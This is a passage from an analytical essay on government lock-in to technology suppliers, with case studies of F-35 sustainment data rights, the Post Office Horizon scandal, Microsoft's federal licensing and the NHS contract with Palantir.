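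The consequences were visible by 2023, when GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* found that the fleet could fly at least one of its missions only about 55 percent of the time, far below the program's goals. Military depots, the government's own heavy-repair workshops, fixed components in 72 days on average, less than half the manufacturers' time, though the depots may have begun with the easier repairs. Yet 73 percent of components went back to the manufacturers because the depots were years behind schedule. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair, although officials considered about 70 percent of those normal for a fleet of this size. To keep jets flying, the program bought new parts, which generally costs more than repairing old ones.

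Missing data was only one cause of the delays. GAO also blamed heavy reliance on contractors and a lack of funding for the depots, and program officials said the lack of funding had historically been the most significant cause. Without its own workshops, the government would still have had to send the parts away even if it had bought every drawing.

Since then readiness has worsened. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports these figures for the US fleet:

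| | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Able to fly at least one mission | 67% of the time | 44% |
| Able to fly all missions | 38% | 25% |

Annual operating and support costs rose from $4.3 billion in fiscal 2021 to $6.2 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. Much of that increase probably came from the fleet's growth from about 450 aircraft in 2021 to more than 800 in 2025. But between 2023 and 2025 the program also raised its estimates of the yearly cost per aircraft in the mid-2030s, by 12 percent for the Air Force's version and 47 percent for the Navy's, partly because the services planned to fly more. Sustaining the US fleet over the life of the program, which runs to 2088, is estimated to cost $1.6 trillion. No one has worked out how much of this cost is due to the missing data.

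The supplier's leverage is clearest in the contract terms. For 2021, Lockheed Martin could earn part of a performance fee if the Marine Corps' F-35Bs were ready for all their missions 13 percent of the time, although the Marine Corps wanted 75 percent. Program officials told GAO it was hard to match the contract to the services' requirements partly because the contractor "has a lot of leverage in negotiations". They also said the services' targets were higher than contractors thought possible, and the program needed to sign contracts on time.

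Between 2020 and 2023, the program paid Lockheed Martin more than $55 million in fees for this measure of readiness. Without adjustments, it would have paid about $30 million. The adjustments were for problems outside the firm's control, such as maintenance the services had put off, and GAO judged that they appeared to follow the contract. The 2024 contract contained no readiness measure. By July 2025, the Pentagon had paid $1.7 billion under it while the aircraft missed the services' minimum requirements, according to the DoD Inspector General (2025). This fits Hart and colleagues' model of contracts with gaps well, since Lockheed Martin could collect the money without breaking the contract because it hadn't promised a level of readiness.

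Relying on a single supplier does not always lead to this result. Pratt & Whitney, the only contractor for the F-35's engine, has met its sustainment targets since 2022.

GAO found that neither the Pentagon nor its main contractors could fully account for the government's F-35 spare parts, so the program risks buying parts it already has. Officials also pay for access to the contractor's computer systems to see up-to-date technical data.

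Congress has ordered the Air Force and Navy to take over management of F-35 sustainment by October 2027. As of March 2026, the Pentagon expected to transfer several parts of that work, including technical data, only by the end of 2028. All seven of GAO's 2023 recommendations were also still open. A new recovery plan calls for $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through fiscal 2031. GAO says the plan does not resolve the long-standing problem of access to technical data.

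### The fight over the right to repair

Vendor lock-in, a dependence on a supplier that is too costly or slow to replace, extends beyond the F-35. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found lock-in in all five programs it examined. GAO had picked programs with known data problems, so this doesn't show how common lock-in is. A Pentagon survey of more than 200 programs found that half had gaps in data or rights that obstructed competition or in-house repair.

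Sometimes armed forces depend on a contractor for one small part. The Navy spent more than a decade trying to buy the rights to make a radio-frequency cable for its F/A-18 fighter, and its mechanics now take the cables from grounded aircraft. On a Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, a repair firm would not replace a broken crane motor without the manufacturer present. The Navy waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick.

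The law is part of the problem. It gives the Pentagon unlimited rights to data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, but makes an exception for "detailed manufacturing or process data". Some repairs require that kind of data, so officials and contractors argue over which rule applies. GAO asked Congress to clarify the law.

In 2025, the House and the Senate both put right-to-repair language into their drafts of the fiscal 2026 defense bill. It would have required contractors to give the military fair access to the parts, tools and information needed for repairs. Army leaders supported the idea, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the Army to seek such terms in its contracts. The services mainly argued that this would improve readiness, because troops far from home can't wait for a company technician. They also argued that a military that can do its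 own repairs can bargain over the price of having someone else do them.

Industry groups objected that firms would invest less in new technology if they had to hand over the results, and that some commercial companies would stop selling to the military. These objections have some merit, since GAO also warns that demanding more data than a program needs can raise the program's price or discourage firms from bidding. The Pentagon has come to rely heavily on commercial products, whose makers rarely include detailed designs in the sale.

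The final fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, left out the right-to-repair language, so its supporters had to look to the fiscal 2027 bill. The act did strengthen the government's position on the F-35 in a more limited way. It required the Pentagon to make sure that contractors had supplied the information needed to account for government property, and to give shared spare parts standard catalog numbers. Those records would help the government find out what it owns, but they don't give it the right to make repairs.

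Agencies can also bargain for data themselves, ideally while the supplier still wants something from them. The Navy obtained a full technical package for the F/A-18 when it bought the last batch of aircraft, although the manufacturer kept the right of first refusal on some work. In 2024, the Air Force said it would in future buy intellectual property rights for its weapons (Montalbano, 2024, *Lessons learned from F-35*).

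### Can modular design keep competition alive?

Buying all the data for a complex weapon may be too expensive, and some of it may not be for sale. Even when the government has paid for most of a system, a contractor may have developed a few components with its own money and kept the rights to them. The Department of Defense calls the result "Swiss cheese" data rights. The government can show rival firms most of the design, but the missing data makes the package useless for competition.

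A modular open-systems approach is meant to limit this dependence. The government lets suppliers keep the inner workings of their components proprietary but requires a full description of each component's size, function and connections to everything else. A rival can then build a compatible replacement without knowing how the original works inside. If none does, the government has to deal with one supplier for that component but can still seek bids for the rest. Since 2019, federal law has required new major weapons programs to use this approach where practicable.

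The logic of modular design is sound, but there is little evidence yet of how much it saves. In January 2025, GAO concluded that the Pentagon needed better planning to obtain the benefits. The Army's Stryker combat vehicle offers indirect support. When the Army sought a firm to fit a new gun to the Stryker, it gave better ratings to bidders that offered more data rights. It got a complete technical package for the gun and its connection to the vehicle. It never got unlimited data rights for the vehicle itself, and in 2024 it signed a five-year support contract with the original manufacturer, without competition, for about $534 million. The case shows that an agency can get the technical data for one part of a system even when it lacks full rights to another, though this may be due to the bidding rules rather than to modular design.

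Modularity also depends on stable interfaces. If the supplier of the central component can change how other parts connect to it, a rival's part may stop working with it. Control of the interfaces is therefore important for a platform such as Maven, which has to work with other companies' models and data.

### Why dependence did not become command

Weapons contractors have gained a great deal from this dependence, including programs that last for generations and a strong claim on future budgets. The F-35 recovery plan illustrates this claim. Navy and Marine Corps officials told GAO that other priorities might limit what they could contribute, but program officials estimated that paying only two-thirds of the bill would cut the gain in readiness by about 14 percentage points. That estimate is an argument for full funding that doesn't depend on any threat from Lockheed Martin. However, none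 of these audits describes a contractor deciding where American forces go or whom they fight.

Part of the reason is that the government takes possession of the weapon and its own people operate it. Lockheed Martin can be slow to supply a part, but the jets it has already delivered still fly under military command. A maintenance dispute usually does damage over weeks or months, which gives officials and Congress time to respond. A model developer that runs its own service could cut off access or change the model's behavior much faster.

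A fighter jet also has no role in deciding whether a war is wise, so its maker gains little influence over that decision by controlling the repair manual. An AI system that ranks targets or drafts a budget contributes to the decision, so a supplier that controls how the system works can influence that decision more directly.

The government's power as a buyer may have held down costs after the mergers. That power matters here too, though it would matter less against a firm with many other customers. US law also requires the Pentagon to keep a core repair capability that the government owns and operates, so that it can respond in an emergency. The F-35 shows that practice can fall far short of such a rule when nobody funds the workshops.

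The division between supporting a force and running it has not always been clear, either. Officials told GAO that the F-35 arrangement gave the government limited influence over critical aspects of maintenance, even in the military's own depots. The Pentagon now says that moving this work to the services will ensure that the government carries out the "inherently governmental functions" needed for readiness. That suggests the contractor had been performing some of those functions, even though commanders kept all of their formal authority.

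## What happened when governments outsourced their computing?

Computing contracts are a closer precedent for AI than weapons contracts are. Officials act on the records a computer system produces, and the supplier usually keeps running the system long after delivery, so it may be the first to know if the records are wrong.

### What Fujitsu knew about Horizon

In July 1999 the Post Office, which the British government owns, signed a contract for Horizon, an accounting system for its branches. ICL Pathway, now part of the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, supplied the system, and every branch used it by early 2002. The Post Office held postmasters, who run branches under contract, liable for shortfalls that appeared in Horizon.

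The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. Postmasters began to complain almost at once. The Post Office still insisted that the figures were reliable, and between 2000 and 2013 it used them to prosecute postmasters in England and Wales. The inquiry concluded that courts across the UK had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that many thousands had wrongly been held responsible for losses. Redress had passed £1.7 billion by October 2026 (Lloyd, 2026, *Post Office scandal*).

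English law made Horizon hard to challenge. Courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK Government sought views on this rule in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). There was plenty of evidence that Horizon was faulty, but much of it was in Fujitsu's support logs, which postmasters could not see. Each conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon worked. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. The court said that those 39 prosecutions had no basis if the Horizon data was unreliable, and that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about the problems.

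The logs came out in a civil case brought by about 555 postmasters. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee had written that one problem "has been around for years". Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts without the postmaster knowing, and its witnesses had to correct their statements about this. At the final hearing, recorded in the High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation* (2019), the judge said he had "very grave concerns" about the truth of evidence Fujitsu employees had given to other courts, and he sent the papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

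The inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon made errors, so the supplier had not simply kept the Post Office in the dark. The Post Office's own figures also suggested errors. In 2007 it issued about £22.8 million of corrections to branch accounts for lottery sales, which ran on a separate computer system. The total had already dropped to £4.5 million by 2011, and fell below £1 million in 2012, when the Post Office automated the transfer of data between the two systems. The judge saw this as fixing a deficiency in Horizon rather than correcting for careless postmasters.

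In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a point-by-point report on one critic's claims about Horizon, but a manager called off the work the same day. The High Court judge could think of no justifiable reason for this. But he also found that the Post Office had relied on Fujitsu for technical information that was not always accurate, and that Fujitsu staff had discussed whether to tell the Post Office about certain problems.

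Fujitsu had an information advantage over the Post Office, which had its own reasons not to ask about faults. None of these findings involves a threat by Fujitsu, so this was not leverage in the strict sense. Once the Post Office had relied on Horizon for its prosecutions, admitting faults would have hurt both of them. An agency that had used an AI system to refuse thousands of benefit claims might be just as reluctant to hear about a fault in the model. It is still unsettled how the blame divides between Fujitsu and the Post Office, because the inquiry has left its evidence on who knew what to later volumes.

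### Why the Post Office could not leave

The Post Office had a very strong reason to change suppliers, yet Fujitsu was still running Horizon in 2026. The contract had been due to end in March 2023. The Post Office's public notice *IT services* (2021) announced a one-year extension without competition, with an option for a second year. It described Horizon as an aging platform, written in outdated programming languages, that combined systems for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail. A new supplier might not receive all the know-how it needed, and the Post Office would have to pay for two systems at once while switching.

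The Post Office tried to build a replacement for Horizon itself. Government reviewers rated the project "currently unachievable" as its budget grew from £180 million to £1.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*. The Post Office eventually abandoned the project, so it had no in-house alternative to use in bargaining with its supplier.

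More extensions followed. The latest runs to March 2027 and is worth about £41 million, and the Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) warns that another six to twelve months may be necessary. Under the procurement rule the Post Office relied on, an extension must be worth less than half of the original contract. The Post Office calculated that £41 million was 4.8 percent of the original £846.7 million. But earlier changes and adjustments for inflation had already raised the contract's total value to £2.438 billion, nearly three times the original. The rule applies to each change separately, much as departments consider each step separately under piecemeal delegation.

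These notices show no obvious sign that Fujitsu raised its price sharply. The 2021 extension was worth £42.5 million, though it covered somewhat different services and nobody else was bidding. That fits the theory of repeated renewals, in which a buyer can find it very hard to switch suppliers and still pay a fairly modest price.

In November 2025 the Post Office said of Horizon that it could not "simply hand this system over to another supplier" by March 2026. During 2026 it hired the consulting firm Accenture, which is taking over the daily running of Horizon from Fujitsu while it develops the back end of the new system, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. Two other firms are supplying software for the counters. This shows how much the difficulty of switching suppliers depends on notice. Even so, Fujitsu may not be gone until 2028,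 and Horizon itself could last until 2033, by the estimate in Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*.

### Microsoft's free upgrades

Horizon was hard to leave because it was old and tangled. A supplier can also create switching costs quickly with a modern product that works well.

In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had broken into US agencies in the SolarWinds attack, partly through a flaw in a Microsoft product. President Biden asked technology companies for help the next summer, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. In November 2024 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported how Microsoft had used the pledge.

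Many federal employees had a Microsoft license called the G3. The company had tried for years to move agencies to the G5, which included its advanced security tools and had a retail price nearly 60 percent higher. Agencies balked, partly because other vendors already sold them some of the same tools. Microsoft now offered the G5 security features free for up to a year, along with consultants who would work inside the agencies, install the products and train the staff. The consultants mattered because an agency with no time to install free software gets little use from it, and an earlier free trial of a tool for detecting attacks had attracted fewer users than Microsoft expected.

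According to former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, was paying for the G5 after its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies upgraded too. Sales staff advised agencies to save money by dropping rival security products that the bundle made redundant, which Microsoft internally called the "take-out" strategy. This would also have made leaving harder, because an agency that had given up its other contracts could not return to them when the free year ended.

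Microsoft gives a different account. Steve Faehl, the security leader for its federal business, said the company was responding to an urgent request from the administration, that agencies were free to use other vendors, and that nothing guaranteed they would buy the licenses. In his view, customers kept the upgrades because the products performed well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products, and John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, said "we knew it worked".

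Renewals alone can't show whether customers were locked in, since satisfied customers renew too. Microsoft's expectations are better evidence. Three former employees said a vice president asked for forecasts of which customers would be paying by the end of the offer, and a former sales leader called this "the end game". Most of these witnesses were anonymous, and one who gave his name, Karan Sondhi, now works for a competitor. But their account matches what Farrell and Klemperer's model predicts of any seller in a market with high switching costs.

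Sellers did not compete for the first contract here, as that model assumes they do. Microsoft treated the free software as a 100 percent discount on existing contracts and supplied the consultants under agreements for free services. Some procurement lawyers thought this sidestepped the rules on open bidding and gifts. Microsoft said the deals were ethical and legal. It also said at first that the White House had reviewed them for antitrust concerns, but Tim Wu, the adviser it had consulted, denied giving any approval. Microsoft then said it had never asked for formal approval. By the end of 2024 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* (2024).

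### The engineers in China

A government can also depend on a supplier without knowing how the supplier does the work. The Defense Department requires that people who handle its sensitive data be US citizens or permanent residents. For nearly a decade, Microsoft met this rule with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands for engineers abroad, some of them in China. Burke (2025) reported in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* that many escorts lacked the expertise to judge what they were entering. An engineer who had helped develop the arrangement said that an escort would have "no idea" if a script labeled as a server repair actually did something malicious.

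Microsoft said it had disclosed the program to the government, but a spokesperson for the Pentagon's own IT agency said that "literally no one" seemed to know about it. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that the company had submitted to the Defense Department and found no mention of operations in China or of foreign engineers. Microsoft declined to comment on the omission. It had earlier pointed to an internal review called "Lockbox", which checks whether a request is safe (Dudley, 2025, *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers to Support Defense Department*).

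Within days of the arrangement becoming public, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. The Pentagon opened an investigation, and Congress's ban on such work became law in December 2025 (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). Microsoft did not try to use the Pentagon's dependence to keep the practice, at least in public. This is good evidence that a state can overrule even a dominant supplier on a specific issue. But the arrangement had escaped Pentagon officials' notice under three presidents until reporters found it.

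ProPublica reported that FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud products, approved a Microsoft product despite serious reservations, partly because it lacked the resources to continue its review. Microsoft said it stood by its products and security measures. FedRAMP has since lost staff, and it also oversees the cloud services through which agencies now buy AI.

### A price rise in the Netherlands and an exit in Denmark

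Some suppliers simply raise the price. In November 2023 the American chipmaker Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one physical server do the work of many. Broadcom stopped selling perpetual licenses for VMware's software and moved customers to subscriptions. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency responsible for highways, waterways and flood defenses, could keep using the software under its perpetual licenses, but it would lose support and updates without a new agreement. The subscription Broadcom offered would have raised the agency's costs by about 85 percent.

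Rijkswaterstaat decided to leave Broadcom and asked it for support until the move was complete. Broadcom refused the agency's terms, so the agency sued. In June 2025 the District Court of The Hague ordered Broadcom to help with the exit for up to two years, or pay €250,000 for each day it failed to, up to €25 million.

VMware presumably did not set its original prices with Broadcom's later strategy in mind, so Rijkswaterstaat may never have received an early discount to offset the increase. The court's remedy protected the agency only from a sudden loss of support, and the agency still had to find a replacement and move to it.

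Denmark's municipalities founded the computing company KMD in the 1970s and sold it to private investors at the end of the 2000s, without first making sure that they had an alternative. KMD kept a monopoly on several systems that every municipality needed, including those for cash benefits and sickness pay.

In 2009 the national association of Denmark's municipalities set up a joint buying organization, Kombit, to break KMD's monopoly. A single town could hardly have paid for a new benefits system, but together the 98 municipalities were a large enough customer to attract suppliers. Kombit wrote common specifications, had shared components built to connect the new systems, and put the main functions out to tender separately. The Danish firm Netcompany won important parts of the work. KMD won others, so the aim was evidently to make it compete rather than to exclude it.

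The change took about a decade, years longer than planned. Municipalities had to keep paying KMD for the old systems while they waited for the new ones, so KMD earned money from the delays. Denmark had advantages that a national government buying AI may lack. Danish law already defined the benefits in detail, and all the municipalities needed much the same software. It is easier to specify a replacement for a system that calculates sickness pay than for one that helps officials decide what the policy should be.

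### Britain's move from integrators to clouds

Britain had started to break up its largest technology contracts at about the same time. A few big integrators held deals worth billions of pounds, and ministers blamed them for high costs and poor results. From 2011 the Cabinet Office promoted open standards, split expiring contracts into smaller parts and adopted a presumption against IT deals above £100 million. An online marketplace made it easier for small firms to sell to government. In 2023/24 they won 44 percent of the spending through its cloud-services framework, according to *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT, UK Government Confronts New Digital* (Horton, 2025).

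Departments took over from the integrators the job of making the parts work together, but didn't hire enough engineers and contract managers to do it well. They also moved much of their computing to the few companies with very large clouds. Chad Bond of the technology firm Zaizi told Horton that "integrator lock-in became platform lock-in". Zaizi is a smaller supplier that gained from the reforms and would gain from more of them, but people without that interest have reached similar conclusions.

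One of them is Bill McCluggage, the Cabinet Office's director of IT strategy from 2009 to 2012. He argues in *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem* that officials rarely question another Microsoft renewal because they have used its products throughout their careers. He also blames license terms and the fees Microsoft charges to move data out of its cloud. Britain's competition authority had already concluded that the cloud market was not working well, partly because of Microsoft's licensing. A parliamentary committee addressed the government's dependence on Microsoft in June 2026, although its criticism of Palantir got most of the attention.

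The size of the dependence is hard to measure. Horton puts public spending on cloud services at more than £1 billion a year, while McCluggage cites a figure of £10 billion. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, could not give an exact total for government technology. He said government quite often does not fully understand what it is buying or how one purchase will limit later ones.

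The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, had made a related criticism in January 2025. *Government's approach to technology suppliers* estimated that the government spent at least £14 billion a year on digital purchases. It found that departments made too little use of their digital experts when buying technology, and that general procurement guidance did not address the particular difficulties of digital contracts. If so, smaller contracts could solve only part of the problem, because a department without people who understand its systems depends on someone else to explain them, however many suppliers it has.

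One of the more practical British remedies separated the data center from the firm that ran the computers in it. Departments had been unable to drop a service provider because their machines stood in its data center. The Cabinet Office set up Crown Hosting, a joint venture with a data-center company, so that departments could change providers without moving their machines. The government can veto a change in the venture's ownership and take the venture over if necessary. Crown Hosting's chief executive told the committee that it held only 3 to 4 percent of the public sector's older IT, measured by electricity use. The arrangement also doesn't solve the problem for a public cloud, where the same company owns the building, the machines and the software that runs them.

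### Does a single bid mean lock-in?

In March 2026 Britain's tax authority gave AWS a ten-year cloud contract worth £472 million. AWS was the only bidder, and McCluggage reports that the parliamentary committee treated the contract as a prime example of market failure. But single bids are common in government IT and do not always mean that the buyer is locked in to a supplier.

In *Winning by Default*, Kang and Miller (2022) examined why US federal agencies receive so few bids for IT and telecommunications contracts. They used contract data to estimate a model in which an agency incurs a cost to find each additional seller and then negotiates the terms. They concluded that another bidder would often add little, because agencies could already limit the profit sellers made from private information by negotiating over the form of the contract, and because sellers competing for the same kind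 of project were fairly similar.

Finding a second seller reduces the expected cost less when sellers' costs are similar. Suppose each seller's cost is either $6 million or $10 million, with equal odds. One seller's cost averages $8 million and the cheaper of two averages $7 million, so a second seller saves $1 million before any effect on rents. If the possible costs are $7.8 million and $8.2 million, the average is still $8 million, but a second seller saves only $100,000. An agency might reasonably decide that this isn't worth months of extra work.

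This explanation is more benign than lock-in, and it probably accounts for some of the single bids that critics complain about. But it applies to the award of a contract, when several firms may be equally able to do the work. Greenstein's older study of federal mainframe purchases suggests that they may no longer be equal once one of them has won. Seeking more bidders may therefore be wasted effort for a new and ordinary system, but very worthwhile before an agency commits to a system it will find hard to leave. The Post Office also recorded a single tender for Horizon in 2021, but by then the number of bidders was a poor guide to how many firms could have built such a system in 1999.

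## Can agencies leave the data-analytics firms they rely on?

Unlike Horizon's contract, the one for England's national health data platform included protections against lock-in from the start. The National Health Service (NHS) chose Palantir in 2023. Three years later ministers announced that the contract would end, but not until 2029, because a review had found it impractical to replace the firm sooner. The case is a good test of how well such protections work, and it also shows how hard it is to tell whether a customer keeps a supplier because it is locked in or because it is being careful.

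### What a customer would have to rebuild

Palantir sells two main platforms. Intelligence agencies, police forces and armies mostly use Gotham, while businesses and civilian agencies mostly use Foundry. Both run on top of the customer's existing databases. Engineers connect each source and write code that cleans the records and puts them into a common format. They then build what Palantir calls an ontology, which maps rows in many tables to things the staff recognize, such as a patient, a bed or an operating theater, and shows how these are related. Administrators set permissions, so that a ward nurse can see names that a national planner can't. The staff work in applications built on the ontology, such as one that shows patients waiting for surgery next to free theater slots.

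The NHS's version, the Federated Data Platform, runs on Foundry. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) describes it as an overlay that gives a single view of separate datasets without copying them all into one central database. Each hospital trust and each integrated care board, the regional body that plans and pays for care, has its own copy of the platform, and NHS England runs a national one.

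A customer can move its raw records fairly easily, since most of them are still in the hospitals' own systems, but the layers above them are harder to move. The table draws on NHS England's *Contract explainer*, except for the last row, which is based on what Martin Wrigley, an MP who has studied the contract, told the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee in June 2026.

| Layer | Who controls it |
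|---|---|
| Patient and hospital records | The NHS, which can export them at any time |
| Common data definitions | The NHS |
| Applications the NHS commissioned | The NHS owns the rights, but they were built for Foundry |
| Foundry itself | Palantir |
| Know-how | Palantir |

The common definitions, which set how every hospital should record a date or a diagnosis, are a real protection because a rival can study them before it bids. Smyth (2025) told Parliament in a ministerial answer, *NHS*, that NHS England had published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

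Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer of NHS Greater Manchester, compared Palantir's platform to a bank vault in which each hospital has a safety deposit box and builds things with the vault's tools. A hospital that changes banks can take its box, but it leaves behind some of the tools, which its staff may never have fully understood. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, told the same hearing that an ontology is not a unique piece of intellectual property and that alternatives exist. He was more concerned about what Palantir had learned from the work, such as how hospital workflows run and which questions staff most often ask of the data. He advised the NHS to get a warranty that its data definitions contained nothing belonging to the firm.

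Palantir says that customers own their data and can export it in open formats, and that much of the code written on Foundry is in common languages such as Python and SQL. That is a fair answer for the records and much of the code that cleans them, but it is less convincing for permissions and applications. Even with a complete list of who may see what, engineers would have to recreate those rules in a product that handles access differently, then test them before any clinician relied on the result.

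### From a £1 trial to a national platform

The NHS first hired Palantir in March 2020, for a token £1, to help build a store of Covid-19 data. That December it gave the firm a two-year contract worth about £23 million. It put neither deal out to competition. The campaign group Foxglove supported a legal challenge to the second, and the government conceded the case in 2021. The £1 deal looks like another cheap first contract followed by a larger one, although a firm also has other reasons to work for almost nothing during a pandemic.

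The NHS did hold an open competition for the permanent platform. In November 2023 it awarded a seven-year contract worth up to £330 million to a consortium of Palantir, the consulting firms Accenture, PwC and Carnall Farrar, and the NHS support body NECS. Preet Kaur Gill, the health minister who appeared before the committee in June 2026, said officials had looked for British companies with the necessary capability and found none. Ben Coleman, an MP on the committee, said Palantir had "lowballed" its way in, though he gave no figures. By 2023 Palantir also had more than three years' experience of NHS data.

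NHS England committed itself to only three years, until March 2027, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice. It says the contract has terms for moving data and services to another supplier and lets the NHS take control of the service in an extreme event. It also says NHS staff develop and maintain many of the national applications. A "Solution Exchange" is supposed to let other firms sell applications that run on the platform, but Shadbolt doubted that a newcomer could yet use it to show that its product was better. Even if the exchange worked well, firms would compete only to supply applications, all of which would still run on Foundry.

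By June 2026, 170 trusts had signed up to the platform and 139 were using it, though it is less clear how many had freely chosen it. NHS planning guidance from October 2025 said that trusts "should" adopt it by 2028-29, but officials later said this was not an order and that trusts with better tools could keep them. The wording matters because local systems are the best evidence that the NHS has an alternative. Greater Manchester's care board built its own system from separate components, any of which it can replace without losing the rest. Hennessy said the system could match anything the Palantir platform did for a care board. It also includes family doctors' records. He did not say the same of the software that runs daily work in hospitals, and Greater Manchester's hospitals use the Palantir platform.

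### Has the platform improved care?

The NHS may have kept Palantir simply because the platform works well. Gill (2026), in the written answer *NHS*, said the platform had helped more than 100,000 additional patients have operations since March 2024, but was only part of the reason for those additional operations. Another minister had told Parliament that the benefits could eventually reach £2.4 billion. Ayub Bhayat, the official responsible for the platform, said the NHS had used it to set up vaccination programs within weeks.

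None of these figures compares hospitals that have the platform with similar ones that don't. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told the committee that nobody yet knew what would have happened without the platform. Hospitals were recovering from the pandemic in any case. Wrigley, drawing on an article in the medical journal The BMJ, pointed out that Chelsea and Westminster, the hospital ministers liked to cite, measured its progress from the period just after the pandemic. Hennessy added that some of the early gains came from removing people from waiting lists who had died or already been treated. That shortens the list without anyone being seen sooner, and a hospital can do it with much simpler software.

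Foxglove's evidence against the platform has a similar weakness. The group found that a third of the trusts using the tools were performing fewer operations than before they adopted them, but those trusts might have performed fewer still without the software. An independent evaluation led by Imperial College London should be more informative, but its final report is due in 2029, the year the contract is supposed to end.

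Hennessy's professional network surveyed its members and found that organizations that had relied on spreadsheets and paper were benefiting most. He agreed with the committee's chair that these organizations were also most at risk of being locked in, since they had little of their own to go back to. A hospital can therefore be both pleased with the platform and dependent on it, and asking its staff whether they want to keep it won't distinguish satisfaction from dependence.

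### Why ministers kept Palantir until 2029

On June 3, 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) described the public sector as dependent on a few large providers and the government as "worryingly comfortable" with that. It named Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and the committee's press notice, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), described Palantir as the most concerning. The committee said lock-in was not inevitable and urged ministers to use the break clause in 2027 and either build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier. The health committee made a similar request in July. In its formal reply in October, the government agreed to draw up a strategy against lock-in but neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation to leave, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government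 unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

The "break clause" in the NHS's contract with Palantir is slightly misnamed, because the contract would have run out in March 2027 unless ministers extended it. They did have to tell Palantir by December 2026 if they meant to let it lapse. The original competition had taken more than 15 months. To repeat it in time, the NHS would have had to start around December 2025, but in June 2026 officials were still waiting for a contract review expected in early autumn. Procurement law has changed since 2023 and may allow a faster process, but Bhayat could not say whether a new supplier could be ready by March 2027.

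The review concluded that switching within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). That was probably true, but only four months were left because the government had waited so long to decide.

On November 16 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS data platform contract would run until March 2029 and that a new tender would begin in the second half of 2027. *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and promised that the tender would favor open standards. Foreign firms may bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS".

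Foxglove had already objected that nobody needed to replace Palantir in four months. *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026) pointed out that the firm must provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends. If ministers had let the contract lapse in March 2027 and used all of that time, Palantir would have left in March 2029, the same month as under the extension. After a termination, though, every hospital would have known that it had to prepare for a different system, whereas under the extension hospitals can keep adding work to the platform and ministers can still change their minds. Termination would also have been risky, because the 24 months would have started before anyone had chosen a replacement.

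The new timetable is tight. Ministers expect the tender to take 18 months. If it opens in July 2027, it would finish around the start of 2029, leaving two or three months to move before the contract ends in March. A tender that opens after September would finish too late. Rob Thompson, the NHS's technology chief, told the health committee that government exits of this kind usually take one to three years, often with the procurement running at the same time. The NHS may therefore need Palantir beyond March 2029, and the contract still has the two one-year extension options, which would take it to March 2031.

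The decision could reflect lock-in, satisfaction or prudence. The review's finding shows that the NHS was locked in over four months. Satisfaction must be part of the explanation, since Thompson said the platform "works incredibly well", but a government that was merely satisfied would be unlikely to have announced a replacement or warned, as Frith did, about "over-dependence". Prudence is harder to distinguish from a longer lock-in, because either would have led to the same announcement in November 2026.

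The NHS's actions in 2027 and 2028 should help show whether it stays with Palantir because it is satisfied or because it is locked in. A prudent customer would list every workflow and permission that has to move, hire engineers who can rebuild them, and avoid adding applications that work only on Foundry. It might also move one hospital to another system as a trial, which would provide the most useful evidence because it would replace guesses about the cost of leaving with an actual figure. If the NHS is locked in, the number of workflows on Foundry will keep growing, few credible rivals will bid, and ministers will use the options to extend the contract. A Palantir win in the new tender would be evidence of satisfaction only if rivals had a realistic chance and the NHS did not choose Palantir simply to avoid the cost of switching.

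The early signs are mixed. *WIN* (2026), by Good Law Project, which campaigned against the contract, says the transition will begin in January 2027. But the government has told care boards to halve their costs, and Bhayat acknowledged that they and NHS England would have fewer digital staff. Danny Beales, another MP on the committee, said the NHS advertised for data engineers at about £49,000, compared with £70,000 or more at private firms. Bhayat replied that his own engineers earned up to £90,000. Hennessy thought the failure to develop staff had already made the NHS too reliant on its suppliers' skills.

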